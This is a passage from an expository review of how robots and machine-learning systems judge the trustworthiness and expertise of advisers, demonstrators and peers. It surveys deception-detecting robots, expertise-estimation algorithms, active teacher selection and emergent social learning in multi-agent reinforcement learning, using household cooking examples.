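| Mature | Helper | 65% | 62% |
| Mature | Tricker | 35% | 38% |
| Immature | Helper | 65% | 62% |
| Immature | Tricker | 65% | 62% |

These probabilities look low after six identical experiences, but the robot always searched the likelier place, so 65% had the same effect as 99%. They also reflect how little the robot had seen, since each adviser had pointed to any one place only three times. The network put the probability that a helper believed what they indicated at 80%, which is what a Beta(1, 1) prior gives after three right answers out of three.

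The mature robot followed helpers and searched the opposite place when a tricker advised it. It also predicted that a tricker would probably know where the sticker was (57%) and point to the other place (62%). The immature robot believed everybody, as the younger children had. This similarity is weak evidence about children, because the researchers built the immature robot not to understand deception. It shows that this deficit would be enough to produce the younger children's mistakes, but other deficits might produce them too.

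The experiment also did not test whether the robot could tell a liar from someone who was honestly mistaken, though Vinanzi and colleagues say that representing the adviser's belief makes this distinction possible. Every adviser had placed the sticker and knew where it was. The mature version treated all wrong advice as deception, so it would have classed the father who misremembered a recipe as a liar.

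The robot's task was also easier because it had only two places to choose between. Someone who is always wrong is then as informative as someone who is always right, because the robot can pick the other place. In a kitchen, if the brother lies and says to bake the fish for three hours, the robot learns only that three hours is wrong, and it still has many other times to try.

### A first guess about a stranger

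Vinanzi and colleagues also wanted their robot to react reasonably to someone it had never met. The robot makes up a history for the stranger from its memories of other people, then trains a new network on that history as if it were real. Of these systems, theirs comes closest to using a learned prior.

It remembers some events better than others. Each memory has an importance:

importance = |surprise of the event − average surprise| / (time since the event + 1)

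Surprise is −log₂ of the event's probability, so rare events are more surprising. Suppose an adviser tells the truth nine times and lies once, leaving aside which side of the table the sticker was on. The surprise of a truth is 0.15, that of the lie is 3.32, and the average is 0.47. Four time steps after each event, the importance of a truth is 0.06 and that of the lie is 0.57. The robot forgets a memory whose importance is 0.005 or less. Above that, it keeps one copy if the importance is at most 0.3, two if it is at most 0.6, and three if it is higher. It therefore keeps two copies of the lie and one of each truth, so the lie makes up 2 of the 11 copies instead of 1 of the 10 memories. The truths would disappear after about 63 time steps, and the lie after about 570.

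To form its initial judgment, the robot picks five of these memories and adds a mirror image of each, with the sticker on the other side. The researchers chose ten memories partly because a shorter history made the robot too quick to trust and a longer one made it slow to revise its judgment. Choosing between Beta(4, 1) and Beta(40, 10) involves the same tradeoff.

In simulations, the researchers introduced the robot to eight advisers, in mixes ranging from all helpers to all trickers, and then had it form 100 first impressions of a stranger. Robots tended to trust the stranger if most of their acquaintances had been helpful, and tended not to if they had often been tricked. The extra weight on betrayals should make a robot somewhat more suspicious than its experience justifies, which may be sensible if being fooled does more harm than ignoring good advice.

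This prior treats all strangers alike, regardless of prestige. But the robot could build a stranger's made-up history from its memories of people with similar prestige. It would start out trusting an admired cook if the admired cooks it had known gave good advice, and it would learn to discount admiration if they were mostly showing off. Prestige would then be another cue that the robot had checked against results. Vinanzi and colleagues did not test this, and the robot would first need to be able to detect prestige.

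Two members of the team developed the idea further with a different robot, the child-sized humanoid iCub. *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind* (Patacchiola and Cangelosi, 2022) describes Thrive, the system they installed in it. Most reinforcement learners need an external reward. Thrive can start learning from people without one because a Bayesian network containing prior knowledge supplies an internal cost instead. The robot repeated two psychological experiments, and its results were in line with the human data.

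A robot that learns this way can trust an adviser on questions it can't check because she was right about ones it could. In the Friday fish example, once the robot has confirmed the grandmother's advice about twenty common fish, it might reasonably believe her about a species it has never cooked. But this only works if someone who is right about the first set of questions is likely to be right about the second. The sprinter's admirers make the same assumption when they take her medical advice.

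### Trusting whoever makes the task easier

*Forming robot trust in heterogeneous agents during a multimodal interactive game* (Kirtay, Oztop and colleagues, 2022) used a signal from inside the robot instead of checking each piece of advice. Nao, a small humanoid robot, had to recall a sequence of patterns made up of sights and sounds. Its memory was associative, so it could recall a whole pattern from part of one. The robot tried to keep down a measure of this processing, which the researchers call cognitive load by analogy with human mental effort.

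When an action led to a high load, Nao asked its partner for help and followed the suggestion. The partner, a person or a Pepper robot, gave reliable, unreliable or random guidance. Nao associated a low load with a trustworthy partner. When the researchers let it choose a partner for the next task, it generally chose one who had been reliable. It identified trustworthy partners equally well whether they were people or robots.

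*Trust in robot-robot scaffolding* (2023) builds on an earlier paper, *Trust me! I am a robot*, which combined this kind of trust with teaching in a purely visual task. In the 2023 study, a robot first compared online instructors by the load it experienced with each. Pepper then helped a less capable Nao learn the task. The results suggest that a robot can use load both to choose a good partner and to support another robot's learning.

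Load is convenient because the robot can always measure it, even if nobody tells it whether an answer was correct. But low load is a sign of good advice only when good advice makes the task easier, as it seems to have done in the recall task. In the kitchen, the robot would have the least work with someone who told it that the fish was already clean and there was no need to check for bones. A robot that minimised effort might come to trust that person more than the grandmother, who makes it check every fillet twice. It would need an outside check, such as a count of the bones people find in the cooked fish, to know that the easier advice was worse.

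Most research on trust between people and robots is about how much people trust the robot. For example, *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) trains models to predict which robot movements people trust more, based on body language and other indicators. The robot could then adjust its speed and its distance from the person. A similar method might one day estimate how much the father trusts the grandmother. That would be evidence of her standing with him, but the robot would still have to find out whether his trust was justified.

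### Advice without a result to check

It was easy to score whether the sticker was under the robot's camera and how far the ball landed from its target, but household advice is often harder to judge. Chance can matter as much as skill, so the robot may need many results to tell which adviser is better. Suppose the grandmother's advice on choosing fish is right 70% of the time and the father's 60%. To have a 95% chance that the better adviser also has the better record, the robot would need to test about 120 pieces of advice from each. If the family buys one fish every Friday, that would take more than four and a half years. The neighbours, who between them have eaten far more of the grandmother's fish, may already have a better estimate of how good her advice is than the robot will have for years.

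Some advice is too dangerous to test. If the aunt says that a wild mushroom is safe, the robot shouldn't test this by serving it. Other advice takes too long to test, such as a claim that a diet will prevent heart disease thirty years from now. In these cases the robot could still use prestige as a starting estimate, but it would get no evidence to overrule that estimate, so it would keep relying on a prior that was meant to be temporary.

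The daughter's objection to buying fish is different because it concerns values. No result would settle it, so the robot can't add to either side of her count. It could treat her family's approval as the result, but it would then learn whose advice the family likes.

A robot can sometimes estimate people's expertise without knowing the right answer, by comparing their answers with one another.

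## Estimating expertise when the right answer is unknown

Suppose the grandmother, the father and the aunt inspect the same few hundred fish and say whether each one is fresh. The robot has no sense of smell, and nobody tells it who was right. But it can count how often each pair agrees and, if their mistakes are independent, use those counts to estimate how accurate each person is.

### Working backwards from agreement

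Two people agree about a fish when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, whether the fish is fresh or stale, then

*P*(agree) = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Say the grandmother is right 90% of the time, the father 80% and the aunt 60%. The grandmother and the father will agree about 74% of the time, the grandmother and the aunt 58%, and the father and the aunt 56%. The robot sees only these three rates of agreement, but they give it three equations with three unknowns, which it can solve to recover 90%, 80% and 60%.

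The equations have a second solution, 10%, 20% and 40%, because people who are usually wrong about yes-or-no questions agree with one another just as often as people who are usually right. The robot has to rule this solution out some other way, for example by assuming that most people do better than chance.

With more people and some missing answers, the robot needs a more general method. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, cite a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene as an early example. It estimates each person's error rate with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the answers and grading the people:

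1. Guess the right answers, for instance by taking the majority view.
2. Score each person against the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to people with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The final answers can differ from the majority's. Suppose the scores settle at 90% for the grandmother, 80% for the father and 60% for the aunt, about half the fish are fresh, and only the grandmother says that a particular fish is fresh. Her opinion multiplies the odds that it is fresh by 9, while the father's divides them by 4 and the aunt's by 1.5. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that she is right.

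The robot can therefore estimate competence without checking results or knowing whom anybody admires, which weakens the third premise. But the method depends heavily on people judging independently. If the aunt repeats whatever the father says, they agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with the grandmother 74% of the time. The same equations give the father and the aunt an accuracy of 100% and the grandmother 74%, although she is the best judge of the three. Copying distorts these estimates just as it distorts a count of the neighbours who come for the grandmother's advice.

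### Skill that varies with the situation

Demonstrations are harder to compare than answers. Filleting a fish takes a long series of movements, and each one changes what the cook has to do next. Two cooks may never face exactly the same situation, and even if they did, there might be several good ways to proceed.

Beliaev and colleagues designed an algorithm for this problem, called ILEED after the initials of their title. It knows who gave each demonstration but not how good anyone is. From the recorded actions, it learns a single policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) together with everyone's skill. It represents each situation *s* by a list of numbers *f*(*s*), which say how much various skills matter there, and each demonstrator *i* by a list *ω*ᵢ, which says how good that person is at each skill. The expertise estimate is

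ρ = σ(*f*(*s*) · *ω*ᵢ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the two skills are filleting and baking, and the grandmother's list is (2, −1). In a situation that calls only for filleting, (1, 0), her expertise is σ(2), or 0.88. In one that calls only for baking, (0, 1), it is σ(−1), or 0.27.

The model then assumes that people mix the best policy with random behaviour:

*P*(action) = ρ × *P*(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions)

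If there are four possible actions and the best policy always chooses the first, the grandmother chooses it 91% of the time when filleting and 45% of the time when baking. For a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously, lower expertise increases the variance of the movements, and an expertise of 0.5 doubles it.

ILEED adjusts the policy and both sets of lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If the policy predicts someone's baking badly, lowering her estimated expertise at baking improves the fit and gives her baking less influence on the policy. Fixing everyone's expertise at 1 turns the method into behavioural cloning, the standard form of imitation learning, which treats all demonstrators as equally good.

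This fit can go wrong because the best policy may look like a clumsy version of another policy. The algorithm could then choose that other policy and underestimate everyone's skill. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the algorithm can recover the best policy if it is given the correct *f*(*s*) and different situations draw on overlapping skills in certain ways. More demonstrators make this easier. In practice, however, the algorithm also has to learn *f*(*s*).

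### What ILEED achieved

ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, improving the final reward by 7% on average and by as much as 60%. In a simulated task of reaching a goal without hitting obstacles, it earned an average reward of 0.91 when only one of the ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. Behavioural cloning earned 0.18. The nine did not dominate the policy ILEED learned because their random mistakes didn't match. If all nine had been taught the same bad technique, ILEED could easily have identified that technique as the best policy.

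The gains were smaller with human demonstrators. Six people of varying ability controlled a robot arm that had to place a square nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven combinations of their demonstrations, compared with 61.6% for the strongest competing algorithm. When the two algorithms learned from all six people, both succeeded 78.0% of the time.

Beliaev and colleagues also tested ILEED on chess endgames from online players, whom they had divided into five groups by rating. Without the ratings or the rules of chess, ILEED put the groups in the right order, with estimates of 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.9328 and 0.9329. This is impressive, but the estimates for the top two groups were almost identical. The test also provides little evidence about whether ILEED could rank individual players, who would each provide far fewer games.

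In all these experiments, the algorithm gave each demonstrator a single level of expertise, because letting it vary with the situation had not helped. In a further experiment that did need this variation, three simulated demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks, and the researchers varied how often each acted well on the other two.

| Chance of acting well outside one's own task | Average demonstrator's reward | Best demonstrator's reward | ILEED's reward |
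|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED combined the three specialists' strengths and did better than any of them when each was poor outside its own tasks. A robot might learn filleting from the grandmother and baking from the father without being told who is good at what. But the researchers had not yet compared ILEED's estimates of skill in each situation with the demonstrators' true skills, so its better performance is only indirect evidence that the estimates were right.

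### When bad cooks make the same mistakes

People's mistakes are seldom random. Someone who learned to fillet from a bad cookbook will make the same wrong cut every time. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by assuming that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, the best one and an inferior one. Demonstrators differ only in their expertise, which is the share of their movements that comes from the best policy.

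LEOS-IL begins by learning to guess who made each movement. Suppose 80% of Ben's movements are good and 20% of Ana's are, and the robot has equally many recordings of each person. A good movement is then four times as likely to be Ben's, and a bad one four times as likely to be Ana's, so learning to tell Ben from Ana also helps separate good movements from bad. The algorithm labels each movement as good or bad, calculates each person's share of good ones, and uses these shares to improve the labels. This wouldn't work if Ben and Ana were equally skilled, because a good movement would be as likely to be Ana's as Ben's.

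The algorithm can also get the labels backwards, like the robot that couldn't tell 90%, 80% and 60% from 10%, 20% and 40%. Pan and colleagues solve this by asking an expert to check five of the labels. If most are wrong, the algorithm swaps all the labels. A single check worked about as well as five. The robot would still have to find an expert, and prestige could help with that even if it were only a rough guide. The neighbours' respect for the grandmother would only need to be a sign that she can tell good filleting from bad.

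The researchers tested LEOS-IL on simulated bodies learning to move, usually with six demonstrators. When the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 10% to 90%, the average errors were below half a percentage point. When it ranged from 5% to 15%, the errors were between about 3 and 13 points. The researchers then varied the number of these low-skilled demonstrators for one four-legged body:

| Low-skilled demonstrators | Average error in estimated expertise | Learner's final reward |
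|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.0 points | 6,051 |
| 4 | 5.8 points | 5,637 |
| 6 | 9.7 points | 5,932 |
| 8 | 2.3 points | 6,147 |

Pan and colleagues say that the estimates get worse with fewer demonstrators. The smallest group did produce worse estimates than the largest, but four demonstrators produced better estimates than six. Each additional demonstrator also supplied another 5,000 recorded movements, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more people from that of more data. With two demonstrators, the algorithm estimated their expertise at 19% and 29%, when it was actually 5% and 15%. It still ranked them correctly, as it did in the larger groups.

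The final reward changed little because LEOS-IL has a second stage, in which the learner practises in the simulation and revises the labels. With six low-skilled demonstrators, only 52% of the movements labelled good in the first stage were actually good, compared with 98% after the second. However, the researchers had set the share of movements to label as good to the true average, 10%, which a robot in a kitchen would not know. When they set it to 20%, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

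When expertise varied widely, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 on the same body, compared with 1,428 for ILEED. The test suited LEOS-IL because the bad movements came from a half-trained policy, as its model assumes, while ILEED's model assumes they are random. LEOS-IL could also practise, whereas ILEED learned only from the recordings.

### Choosing whom to ask

These algorithms learn from demonstrations that somebody has already collected. A household robot can also ask questions, but people's time is valuable, so it has to decide when a question is worth asking and who should answer it. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied how to choose the teacher, using a standard formula for how people choose between two items:

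*P*(choose *i* over *j*) = exp(β*U*(*i*)) / [exp(β*U*(*i*)) + exp(β*U*(*j*))]

*U* is an item's utility, or value, and β is the teacher's "rationality", here meaning only how reliably the teacher chooses the item with the higher utility. A teacher with a β of 0 chooses at random. If the two utilities differ by 1, a teacher with a β of 1 makes the better choice 73% of the time, and one with a β of 3 makes it 95% of the time. The teacher with a β of 1 would also reach 95% if the utilities differed by 3, because the probability depends only on the product of β and the difference in utility.

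A robot can sometimes learn more from a teacher with a lower β than from the one with the highest. A perfectly reliable teacher who prefers cod to mackerel will always say so, whether she prefers it slightly or enormously. A less reliable teacher will sometimes choose the mackerel, and more often if the difference is small, so the frequency of these mistakes shows how large the difference is. In a simulation of restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers, Barnett and colleagues' algorithm selected whichever teacher had the highest expected improvement to its estimates. It learned more accurately than an algorithm that always asked the most rational teacher. At first it selected teachers with a high β, whose answers showed which restaurants were better, and later it selected less rational ones, whose answers showed by how much.

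*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for asking teachers questions. Its model, the Hidden Utility Bandit, is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. At each step, the learner can pull one of several arms to get an item. It sees the item and receives its utility, but is never told what that utility is. Alternatively, it can accept the penalty and ask one teacher which of two randomly chosen items is better. The learner tries to collect as much utility as possible, with earlier rewards counting for more.

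Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a probability for every combination of utilities and arms it considers possible. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures, some beginning with pulling an arm and others with asking a teacher. It then takes the step with the highest expected total after subtracting a penalty for any questions, so it asks only when the answer might improve later choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

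In one example, a program recommends conferences to a student. Papers about applications are worth 8 to her, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6, and another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The program therefore has to learn how much better applications are than benchmarks, but a nearly perfect professor, with a β of 50, would choose applications over benchmarks in both cases.

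Freedman and colleagues point out that a less reliable professor, with a β of 0.01, can in principle be more informative. But he would choose applications over benchmarks 50.75% of the time in the first case and 50.25% in the second, so the program would need roughly 100,000 of his answers to tell the two cases apart with 95% reliability. With a professor whose β was 1, about two dozen answers would be enough.

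The researchers ran each algorithm 25 times on each of 20 such problems, with 1,000 steps per run. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest average reward and learned the utilities most accurately. A version that could choose when to ask but not whom to ask earned less and usually failed to find the best conference. Other algorithms, which asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, found the best conference but spent more of their time asking. They also had to estimate utilities from the professor with a β of 0.01, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to the poor teacher.

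Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner already knows each teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues make the same assumption in their main algorithm but also show how to estimate β from a teacher's choices. If a teacher picks the worse of two items with probability *P*, the estimate is

estimated β = ln(1/*P* − 1)

A teacher who makes this mistake 27% of the time gets about 1, and one who makes it 5% of the time gets about 2.9. These numbers measure the teachers' relative reliability if both compared the same two items. In a simulation, the typical error was about 0.25 on a scale where the better teacher had a β of 1. The learner must also know which item is worse, and the formula assumes that this item is worse for every teacher.

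### Watching peers whose rewards are hidden

In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. Their learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees its own rewards. It also sees which options its peers choose, but not their rewards or goals. The peers may be experts, beginners or agents with a different task, and none of them is trying to teach.

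The learner first works out *p*(*a*), the probability that option *a* is the best for it, given its own rewards so far. It also estimates *q*ᵢ(*a*), the share of peer *i*'s choices that go to that option, with more weight on recent choices. For each peer it then looks for a policy that stays close to both *p* and *q*ᵢ while being as decisive as possible. A quantity borrowed from physics, called free energy, measures how far a policy falls short of these three aims. For the best policy it equals −*c* log *Z*ᵢ, where

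*Z*ᵢ = Σₐ *p*(*a*) *q*ᵢ(*a*)^(1/*c*)

and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. The learner uses the policy with the lowest free energy, which is the one with the highest *Z*. It also calculates a value for itself and relies on its own experience if that value wins.

Suppose there are three fish stalls, *c* is 0.5, and the robot's purchases so far suggest a 60% chance that the first stall is best, 30% for the second and 10% for the third. Ana goes to the first stall 80% of the time and to each of the others 10%, which gives her a *Z* of 0.39. Cal goes to the third stall 80% of the time and to each of the others 10%, which gives him a *Z* of 0.07. The robot would follow Ana's lead and go to the first stall about 99% of the time. If it had never bought fish and considered every stall equally likely to be best, Ana and Cal would both have a *Z* of 0.22, and it would have no reason to prefer either.

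In simulations with ten options, the learner did about as well as it would have alone when its only peer chose at random or always chose the worst option. It could also pick out one good peer from a group that included three who always chose the worst option and two who chose at random. Even peers who were still learning helped it learn faster. A rival method that is more optimistic about its peers tended to do better when one of them always chose the best option, but much worse when none was useful.

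The learner had more trouble with a peer whose favourite option was the learner's second-best. It followed that peer until its own experience showed that another option was better. Mirzaei and colleagues say their method needs improvement for groups where everyone else's best option is inferior for the learner.

A robot can use this method to find a good fish stall because it can count the bad fish it brings home. It could use the method to decide whether to buy fish at all only if it already had a reward based on how good or bad buying fish is. It would then follow people whose choices fitted the values it started with.

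### Disagreement counted as error

Suppose the robot asks five people ten yes-or-no questions about values, such as whether the family should eat lobster or keep hens in cages. Four of them give identical answers to all ten. The fifth, the daughter, agrees with them on only four. A method that assumes each question has one right answer and takes the majority's answer as correct will score the other four at 1.0 and the daughter at 0.4, even though she may have applied her own values consistently to all ten.

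The score also affects how the robot uses her later answers. An accuracy of 0.4 on yes-or-no questions is worse than chance, so if the robot uses the method that alternates between guessing answers and grading people, it will count her saying that something is wrong as slight evidence that it is acceptable.

The other methods would treat her differently, depending on what they assume people have in common:

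| Method | What the learner observes | What it assumes people share | Likely result for the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between answers and people | Everyone's answers | One right answer to each question | An accuracy of 0.4 |
| ILEED | Everyone's actions | One best policy | An expertise of 0, the same as guessing |
| LEOS-IL | Everyone's actions, a few expert checks and its own practice | One best policy and one inferior policy | A low expertise, if the expert sides with the majority |
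| Active Teacher Selection | Choices between pairs of items | One utility function | A rationality of 0, so her answers are not worth paying for |
| Free-energy method | Peers' actions and its own rewards | No shared utility | Depends on whether her choices suit the learner |

Freedman and colleagues address only teachers who share a utility function, and consider how to combine different people's values an open problem beyond the scope of their work. Barnett and colleagues likewise leave teachers with different reward functions to future research. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of rationality could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so that a learner queries some groups too rarely and misses their perspectives. Such estimates could reproduce a bias towards high-status people even though the algorithm has no information about status.

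The robot could check the daughter's consistency by asking her the same ten questions a month later. If she had answered by tossing a coin, the chance of repeating all ten answers would be 1 in 1,024. Matching answers would show that she isn't guessing, but not that she disagrees with her family about values. Someone who wrongly believes that fish can't feel pain will also give the same answers every month. The robot would have to ask for her reasons and check whether she changes her mind when a factual claim behind them turns out to be false.

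The model could also allow for two groups with different values, each with its own right answers. The daughter would form one group and the other four people the other. But she would then agree perfectly with her group whatever she said, because she is its only member. The more freely the model lets people differ in their values, the less can be inferred about anyone's competence from their disagreements.

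## Artificial learners that copy successful or popular peers

The robots and algorithms described so far compare teachers by a rule that a programmer wrote. A reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error from rewards, might instead discover that some agents are worth following. Researchers have tested this in simulated worlds where a learner can see other agents but is not told how to interpret them.

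### Goal Cycle

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game called Goal Cycle, played on a 13-by-13 grid with obstacles and three identical goal tiles whose positions change in every episode. An agent has to keep visiting the tiles in a certain order, but the tiles don't show the order. It receives +1 for the first tile it reaches, whichever that is, +1 for each later tile in the right order, and −1.5 for a tile out of order.

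Three tiles allow only two cyclic orders, so after the first tile, an agent that doesn't know the order has an even chance of choosing the next one correctly. Its expected reward for that choice is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5, or −0.25. If it stops after the first tile, it is sure of a total of 1. A skilled agent takes the risk, because once it has found the order it can collect a reward at every tile for the rest of the episode. An agent that still makes mistakes tends to learn to stop.

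The researchers trained experts by starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it. They then put a novice on the grid with two experts. Each agent received only its own rewards, so the experts had no reason to teach and the novice was not rewarded for imitating them. The novice saw an image of a seven-by-seven-square area of the grid near it, and could not access what the experts saw or which actions they chose.

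Every agent also had a colour, which depended on what the researchers called its "prestige" value, *c*:

*c*ₜ = 0.99*c*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ if *r*ₜ ≥ 0, and *c*ₜ = 0 if *r*ₜ < 0

share of blue = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*ₜ))

Here *r*ₜ is the agent's reward at step *t*, and the rest of the colour is red. Suppose an agent starts with a *c* of 0 and two of the tiles are only two steps apart:

| Step | Reward | *c* | Share of blue |
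|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches its first tile | +1 | 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 73% |
| Walks towards the next | 0 | 0.99 × 1 + 0 = 0.99 | 73% |
| Reaches the right tile | +1 | 0.99 × 0.99 + 1 = 1.98 | 88% |

If the agent then steps on a wrong tile, *c* immediately falls back to 0. The paper describes an agent in that state as red, although the formula makes it an even mix of red and blue.

### Why watching experts was not enough

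Novices that used an ordinary reinforcement learning method gained nothing from the experts. In all five training runs, they earned at most 1 and never learned to follow the cycle.

Ndousse and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simpler example, in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it. A common family of learning methods adjusts the agent's policy in the direction

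Σₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) *R*ₜ

where π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the agent took, ∇log π is the change to the network that would make this action more likely, and *R*ₜ is the reward the agent went on to earn. Suppose the novice watches an expert open the door but earns nothing itself in that episode. Every *R*ₜ is 0, so every term in the sum is 0 and the network doesn't change. The expert's reward makes no difference, because the novice never receives it.

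Methods that estimate the value of each action have a similar problem. While no reward arrives, all the estimates shrink towards zero, and a network can output zero everywhere without representing the door. Rewards are a little easier to earn in Goal Cycle, where a novice can always get 1 from its first tile, so the argument doesn't apply there exactly. It still shows how an agent can watch an expert for a long time and learn nothing.

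The remedy was to give the network a second task, which was to predict the next image from the current one and the agent's own action. The network's error is

*J* = average of |*s*ₜ₊₁ − *ŝ*ₜ₊₁|

where *s*ₜ₊₁ is the next image and *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ is the prediction. If the network predicts that the door will stay shut and the expert opens it, the error is large and training changes the network, even though the novice earned nothing. Because the experts appear in the images, the network can predict well only if it represents where they are likely to go. Nothing forces the novice to go there too, and if following an agent leads to penalties, the novice can learn to avoid it.

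With this addition, some novices matched or beat the experts, while others failed entirely. The exact count is unclear. According to the paper's text, most of the runs that used prediction beat the experts. According to a figure caption, four out of five runs did, but with a variant that reproduces the current image instead of predicting the next. Agents that trained alone with the prediction task still earned at most 1, so prediction helped only when there were experts to watch.

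The best novices beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and took any penalties, then following it once it had found the order. When the researchers used less skilled experts, the novices still did better than agents trained alone, but they surpassed the experts in only one run in five. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong tiles, the novices didn't come to rely on the experts at all, presumably because they could find the order themselves without being penalized.

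### New places and absent experts

The researchers then tested the trained agents, without further training, in three new environments: a version with four tiles, a larger grid divided into four rooms, and a maze. Four tiles allow six cycles, so a blind guess after the first tile is right only a third of the time and has an expected reward of −0.67. The original experts, which had trained only with three tiles, received large negative scores. The social learners had also trained only with three, but they followed new experts that knew the four-tile game, and they scored higher than the original experts. They also did better than the original experts in the maze. Agents trained to reproduce the original experts' recorded actions did worse than those experts in all three environments.

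The social learners had therefore learned to follow whichever expert was present, not just a particular route, but this could make them helpless alone. In one run, after about 500,000 episodes, an agent's performance without experts began to fall because it had stopped exploring for itself. A kitchen robot with the same habit would be useless when the grandmother was away. Including experts in only a quarter of the later episodes fixed this. The agent could still follow experts, and it did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

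### What the colour measures

The colour is a success cue, because it depends only on the agent's own rewards and not on what other agents think or do. Ndousse and colleagues call it a prestige cue, and describe prestige bias as a preference for learning from people who seem highly successful or competent. But the craftsman in his shed would turn blue even if nobody ever visited him, and the silence of the boss's staff would not affect her colour. An expert would lose its blue at its first wrong tile even if every novice followed it.

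It is also an unusually good success cue because it is always up to date, it measures performance at exactly the task the novice is learning, and no agent can fake it. The grandmother has no visible marker that tracks the quality of her fish this closely.

The paper reports no run without the colour, so how much it helped is unknown. A novice might have done nearly as well by watching how the others moved, since an agent that keeps circling the tiles in the same order probably knows the order. In another test, the researchers added two randomly moving agents to the maze, and the social learners still outperformed the alternatives. But random wandering looks different from heading for a goal, so the learners may not have needed colour to tell the agents apart.

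Ndousse and colleagues leave open how a learner could judge another agent's performance when no such cue is visible. According to the theory of prestige, people in that situation should look at whom others defer to.

### From the common solution to the best one

In Goal Cycle, a novice could see signs of success but not of popularity. Ha and Jeong (2023), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, showed their agents both. Each agent held a solution of 15 zeros and ones, like a recipe with 15 yes-or-no choices. The payoff ranged from 0 to 100, and the value of each choice depended on several others, just as rinsing the fish might help only if the cook also salts it. Agents therefore couldn't find the best of the 32,768 possible solutions by improving one choice at a time.

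In each of 200 steps, an agent saw the solutions of three randomly chosen neighbours, their payoffs, how the payoffs ranked and how common each solution was among the three. The agent received this information as unlabelled numbers, so it had to learn which mattered. It then produced a new solution and kept whichever of the old and new solutions had the higher payoff. All 100 agents used the same policy, which training adjusted to increase each agent's own payoff.

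The policy passed through four stages. Suppose one neighbour's solution pays 80 and the other two share a solution that pays 30. An agent would behave roughly as follows:

| Stage of training | If its own solution pays 50 | If its own solution pays 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tries a random solution | Tries a random solution |
| From about 1,500 rounds | Tries the common solution, worth 30 | Tries the common solution, worth 30 |
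| From about 2,500 rounds | Copies the best solution, worth 80 | Tries the best neighbour's solution, worth 80 |
| After 3,000 rounds | Copies the best solution, worth 80 | Tries a random solution |

The random search in the last stage supplies solutions that no agent has tried. If all the agents only copied one another, they would soon run out of new solutions to copy, which is the problem behind Rogers' paradox. Ha and Jeong describe the search as long-term cooperation because it rarely helps the agent that does it but can help the others later.

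The final policy had an average payoff of 83.03, compared with 77.54 for the best of 12 hand-written strategies. That strategy also copied a neighbour who was doing better and otherwise searched at random, but the learned policy copied imperfectly. On average it reproduced each digit correctly about 96% of the time, so roughly half its copies contained at least one change. A policy trained with payoffs that changed every 50 steps reproduced each digit correctly over 99% of the time, and one trained in a simpler, longer game did so about 93% of the time. Each of these two policies did better than the other in the conditions it had trained in.

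Information about how common each solution was mainly helped agents discover copying sooner. Once they had learned to use payoffs, they ignored popularity, even in the simpler game where the best hand-written strategy was to follow the majority. This fits the view that learners should use results when they can see them. It is weaker evidence about learners that cannot see results, since every agent here could.

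This experiment also dealt with the popularity of solutions, not of people. If two of three neighbours fillet from the tail, the robot learns that the method is common on the street, but not whether those neighbours admire the grandmother or have even met her.

### Following an expert without modelling its thoughts

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, examined how much a learner can gain from an expert without modelling what the expert believes, the most complex way of representing prestige described earlier. Their simulated agents searched a walled grid with four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. Agents lost 1 point for most steps, and an episode ended when the agent found a reward or had taken 40 steps. The learner could watch an expert for the first ten episodes and was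 alone for the last ten. The expert had already practised for 120 episodes in the same grid.

The researchers compared two simple ways of using the expert. Decision biasing changes what the learner does:

π = (1 − ω)π_own + ωπ_expert

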